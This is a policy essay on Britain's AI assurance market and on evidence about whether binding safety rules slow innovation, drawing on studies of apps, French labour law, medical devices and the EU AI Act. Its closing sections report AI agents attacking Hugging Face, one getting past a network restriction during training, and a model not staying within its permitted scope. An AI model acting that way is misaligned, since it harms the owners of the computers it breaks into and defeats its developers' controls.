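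To reach that total, the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. An investor in such companies has a reason to be optimistic. The forecast also counts much more than testing and auditing, including research on alignment (making systems pursue their developers' goals), security hardware, and tools for labelling AI-generated content. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a responsible future for AI* values Britain's mature cybersecurity assurance industry at nearly £4 billion. If the world market reached only a tenth of the forecast, the same British share would bring in about $2.3 billion, a respectable niche but not enough to transform the economy.

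Britain has some advantages. AISI is well known abroad, and several start-ups already sell testing and auditing tools. The government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025, and Kendall later mentioned an £11 million AI Assurance Fund. According to techUK, a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, is working on the auditing profession, and the National Physical Laboratory has opened a centre for AI measurement.

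Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways say that companies hesitate to invest because they don't know what the rules will be or whether anyone will buy. They want a three-year plan for mandatory standards where the risks are significant, and expect compliance to create demand, as emissions standards did for climate technology. They are probably right about demand, since a company will buy an audit if the law requires one. But domestic spending on audits is a cost to the companies that have to buy them, and it adds to national income only if the audits prevent losses or help to sell more AI, unlike export income, which comes from foreign customers.

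Demand from those customers doesn't depend on Britain having a regulator, because the EU's AI Act already requires evaluations of the most advanced models and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Strict rules at home might give British firms experience and a reputation before their rivals, but government purchasing could provide some of both without a new law.

Foreign markets may be harder to enter. The EU would have to recognise British assessors before they could officially assess high-risk AI systems there. American developers might refuse to let foreign firms examine their most sensitive models, as Anthropic refused to let anyone outside the United States have Mythos 5.1. British firms would probably find more work checking ordinary business products, where secrecy matters less and there are many more customers.

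An export industry would also compete with AISI for the few people who can do this work, and would pay them better. AISI's reputation for honest results would be one of British firms' main selling points. If ministers asked AISI to promote those firms, it would have a reason to judge them leniently. A similar conflict, on a larger scale, led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The business department could promote the exports instead.

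## Whether binding rules slow innovation

Safety rules could delay new models or deter a start-up that would have built something better, even if they also make buyers more willing to use AI. Most AI rules are too new to have produced good evidence either way, so the best studies come from other fields, such as phone apps, French labour law and medical devices.

### Five effects of a rule

A rule can delay a product, for instance by making the developer wait for approval. It can impose a fixed cost, such as a compliance officer's salary, which a company pays regardless of how many customers it has. An unclear rule leaves developers unsure what will pass. A rule may also lead a company to keep its product out of a market. But a clear rule can speed up approval and encourage research into safer products.

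A body that only tests can cause most of these effects too, usually on a smaller scale.

| Effect | How a binding rule causes it | Whether a body that only tests causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The developer waits for approval or has to repair a fault first | Yes, if the developer holds the launch until the results arrive |
| Fixed cost | Paperwork, audits and compliance staff | A little, since engineers have to set up access and answer questions |
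| Uncertainty | Nobody knows what the regulator will accept | Yes, if the procedure is secret or the government may legislate later |
| Withdrawal | The company keeps its product out of the market | Rarely, since it can refuse the test and sell anyway |
| Gains | Clear requirements speed up approval and redirect research | Yes, through published methods and the flaws it finds |

Labour's promised AI bill has created uncertainty in Britain without becoming law. Developers have spent more than two years guessing what it might require, and the public has had none of its protection.

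### Phone apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, strengthened people's rights over their personal data and allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever was higher. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%.

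Janßen and colleagues think the new apps that were never launched matter more than the existing apps that left the market. The apps that left had few users, but developers can't reliably predict which new app will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successful apps. The number of apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Using an economic model, they estimate that the long-run loss is 32% of the benefit consumers get from apps, though the model leaves out any privacy gains that consumers don't notice.

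A response from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes much of the loss of apps to Google. In 2018 Google cleared outdated apps from its store on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by about a tenth after the law, not much more than before.

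This criticism weakens the finding about old apps much more than the one about new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals in Apple's store also fell by half, which Google's clear-out can't explain. However, arrivals were already falling before May 2018. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app boom may have been ending anyway. A comparison with unaffected apps would help to settle this, but such apps are hard to find because the law covers any firm in the world that handles EU residents' data.

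Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These are the developers' own accounts, but they make it hard to doubt that the law kept some products off the market. The survey may understate the loss because it missed developers who had gone out of business.

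The GDPR applied to thousands of tiny developers, whereas the main proposals for frontier AI cover a handful of very large ones. The study therefore supports exempting start-ups from a frontier law more than it supports having no law.

### A threshold at 50 employees

When French companies reach 50 employees, they have to create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, tests whether firms innovate less to avoid crossing this threshold.

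The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Since firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms responded when their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Firms generally innovated more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below 50 employees. The researchers estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

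The loss was limited to incremental patents. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway has a reason to aim for an innovation big enough to justify the added burden of the rules. The 5.7% figure also comes from a model that treats the rules as a tax and leaves out any benefits to workers.

Other studies of labour law have found different effects. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of American states that found stronger job protection increased innovation, possibly because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't easily threaten to dismiss them. Another study they cite compared countries and found that job protection harmed radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the opposite of the French result.

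AI laws have thresholds too. Illinois requires audits only from developers with revenue above $500 million, so a company just below that level has some reason to stay there, but a weak one, because even a $5 million audit would cost it only 1% of its revenue. Thresholds based on computing power are easier to dodge, since a developer can stop training slightly short of the limit. A legislature could reduce the temptation by making the duties increase gradually with model size.

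### Medical devices

Medical devices are a closer match for a system of approving AI models, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of them before sale. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than later devices of the same kind. By her rough calculation, a delay that long costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were also less likely to introduce the first device of a new kind.

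Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, so unfamiliar technology probably doesn't explain the extra wait. Published guidelines made much more difference. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that later approvals took about 40% less time, or 6.1 months, once the FDA had issued guidance. This result covers only nine kinds of device, but it suggests that much of the delay came from officials and companies not knowing what evidence was enough. An AI institute without any powers could help with that by publishing its test methods.

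Nanomedicine, which uses tiny particles to deliver drugs, had a similar problem. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examines the period around a 2007 FDA report on how it would regulate the field. Uncertainty about the rules slowed the move from research to practical use, particularly for the newest topics. The study attributes this to reduced business activity, so companies seem to have held back while research continued.

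Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device that the FDA moved into a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it did not move. Approval in the strictest class cost companies about $75 million on average, compared with $24 million in the middle one. After a move from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and device submissions rose by 140% to 315% relative to the unmoved devices.

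These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Using what appears to be an earlier version of the study, Fiedler calculates in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* that patents rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. These are still big increases for one kind of device.

Rogers found no significant rise in serious adverse events after these moves, and serious events fell when devices went from the middle class to the lightest. He thinks legal liability explains much of this, because FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection from lawsuits and they took more care after losing it. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which can't escape a big damages claim as easily by going bankrupt. Fiedler describes the adverse-event results for devices moved out of the strictest class as mixed and somewhat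 noisy, so the safety finding is less certain than the one about patents.

All of these devices were established products, such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a product fails, can encourage innovation but increase risk. Frontier AI is at that stage. His study is a better argument for a law that requires regular reviews and drops duties that prove unnecessary than for starting with no duties.

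Strict testing can also leave people better off even though it keeps some products off the market. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the EU and American markets for coronary stents, small tubes that hold a heart artery open, from 2004 to 2013. Regulators in both markets required evidence of safety, but the FDA also required evidence that a stent worked well, usually from a large trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

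European doctors knew much less about the stents they were choosing, since companies had published a trial for only 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved. While a stent was going through an American trial, European doctors used it more and their use became steadier, which suggests they were learning from the results. Stents outside these trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town estimate that the American requirements were about right, and that Europe could have increased the total benefit from stents by 3% to 7% with more testing.

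Both markets had safety rules, so the study can't measure the value of having such rules. It does show that the benefits of extra testing can outweigh the harm from delay, at least where buyers see the results. Grennan and Town also found that European doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use of the stents, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. If monitoring after sale had taught them as much as trials did, at no extra cost, regulators could have shortened the trials and increased the total benefit by 15% to 18%. For AI, this supports incident reports and good logs, which might let a government require less before release.

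### Products withheld from Europeans

The best-known AI product missing from the EU in 2026 is Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant. Apple launched it in September, but not on iPhones and iPads in the EU. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple has no date for its arrival there. British customers got it at launch, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

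The delay of Siri AI in the European Union concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, rather than the AI Act. It still looks like a perfect example of regulation slowing innovation. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let rival assistants work with its devices. Apple argues that this would give other companies' AI systems nearly unlimited access to a phone, including the power to send messages and make purchases. PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026) reports that Apple proposed launching Siri AI first and introducing a secure intermediary for rival assistants over 18 months. The Commission refused this proposal.

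The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision to withhold the product was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. In his view, Apple had simply asked for an exemption from the law. Apple could have opened its system to rivals, but without the law it would presumably have launched in Europe as it did in Britain. The case shows that a large company will withhold a product from a market of 450 million people rather than redesign it in a way it dislikes. A duty to let AISI test a model wouldn't require a redesign, so it would be much less likely to lead a company to withhold its product.

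Data protection rules have also delayed the launch of language models in Europe, according to research covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). An American export control took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June. Attributing a product's absence from Europe to AI safety regulation therefore requires checking which law kept it out and whose law it was.

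### What the AI Act costs

The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, puts the cost of compliance at about €29,300 a year for each AI system. This closely matches an estimate in a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study's example system cost €170,000 to develop, so complying would cost about 17% of that every year.

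The estimate covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the testing of frontier models. It is also a forecast made before the law existed. A company that already keeps good records would pay less than one starting from nothing.

Even if the estimate is right, the burden depends on the size of the company. A start-up with one such system and €500,000 in sales would spend almost 6% of its revenue on compliance. A company with €500 million in sales would spend less than 0.01% on the same system. The burden on small companies is the most convincing complaint about the Act, but it hardly applies to companies as large as OpenAI or Google.

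European makers of medical devices have complained about regulation for years. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that delays under the EU's device rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports until 2026. It describes two new studies, an economic model and a survey of manufacturers. This history is a reason for caution about similar claims regarding the AI Act, where the evidence is even newer.

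The EU postponed the high-risk duties on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to begin, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

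FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, attributes the postponement to the need to have technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement began. Otherwise, companies would have had to comply without being told how. Stern's results suggest that finishing the standards will help more than the extra time alone. Opponents of the Act may treat the postponement as an admission that the Act was holding back European companies, but FEDIL's reason is narrower.

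Postponement also has drawbacks. Companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no advantage over those that waited, and other companies may take the next deadline less seriously. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to mistake the change for a broad pause in regulation. For example, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026.

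### Investment in Britain and the EU

Britain has attracted more private investment in AI than any EU country over the past decade, and it has no equivalent of the AI Act. This is weak evidence that binding rules slow innovation, because Britain was ahead long before the Act became law in 2024. It also had Google DeepMind, several leading universities and Europe's largest financial centre, none of which depended on the rules for AI.

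Comparing Britain with the United States shows how much causes other than regulation matter. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. Neither country had binding national rules for frontier models, yet American investment was 24 times as large in an economy about eight times the size. Since two countries with similarly light rules can differ by that much, a smaller gap between Britain and France is weak evidence about the AI Act's effect.

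National investment totals also fluctuate from year to year. In 2025, the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single round, enough to change France's position.

A better test would compare investment in EU companies that make high-risk products, such as hiring software, with investment in EU AI companies whose products fall outside the high-risk rules. Both groups face the same energy prices and capital markets. If investment shifted away from the high-risk companies as December 2027 approached, and continued to do so afterwards, the Act would be the likely cause.

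### What a 30-day review costs

The voluntary American review can last up to 30 days, which is a long time in this industry. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the developer at the top of the research organisation Epoch AI's index of model capabilities typically stayed there for about seven weeks before another overtook it, and 30 days is about 60% of that time.

Whether a developer loses that time depends on who else has to wait. Suppose company A finishes a model today and company B finishes a slightly better one in 49 days.

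| Who waits 30 days | A launches | B launches | A's time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 days |
| Both | Day 30 | Day 79 | 49 days |
| Only A | Day 30 | Day 49 | 19 days |

Suppose company A is 49 days ahead of company B, and a safety review delays a release by 30 days. If both wait for the review, customers get each model a month later, but A keeps its whole lead. If only A waits, its lead shrinks to 19 days, and if it had started only three weeks ahead, B would release first. A voluntary review therefore hurts careful companies most and helps rivals that skip it. On this point, developers that intend to cooperate anyway should prefer a compulsory review.

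A binding rule has to cover every serious competitor to avoid changing their relative positions. An American law that didn't reach Chinese developers would narrow American companies' lead over them by up to 30 days.

A month of official testing would delay each launch by a month, but it wouldn't reduce the number of launches, because a developer can work on the next model while officials test the current one. If the developer gives officials access while it finishes its own safety tests, the extra wait may be close to zero. A month's delay is harder on a start-up with six months of cash left, which would spend a sixth of that cash while waiting for revenue.

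The delay also costs users. If the Commons committee's £400 billion a year built up evenly over ten years, a permanent one-month delay would cost about £3.3 billion a year. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the whole gain depends on having the newest model immediately, and most firms take much longer than a month to adopt anything. If a tenth of the gain depended on the newest models, the cost would be about £330 million a year, which a review might offset by preventing one serious cyberattack.

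### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays of roughly this length in 2026, though no law required them. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

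OpenAI went further in September after an agent in training got past a network restriction. It announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

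A pause in training probably sets a developer back more per day than a review before release. During a review, researchers can keep working on the next model, while a training pause delays that model and perhaps the one after it. The two-week pause alone equalled more than a quarter of a typical lead, and OpenAI's rivals had no obligation to pause at the same time.

None of this stopped OpenAI from competing. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the two-week pause, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the beginning of December. So it is hard to argue that a month's wait would ruin a leading developer.

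A regulator's delays could be more disruptive than the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves. The companies decided when to stop and which work to stop, with full knowledge of their own systems and schedules. A regulator would know less and might delay a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one. But the companies stopped only after their agents had broken into other people's computers. Rules requiring live monitoring and tighter network controls from the start would also have delayed work, but possibly by less than the pauses did.
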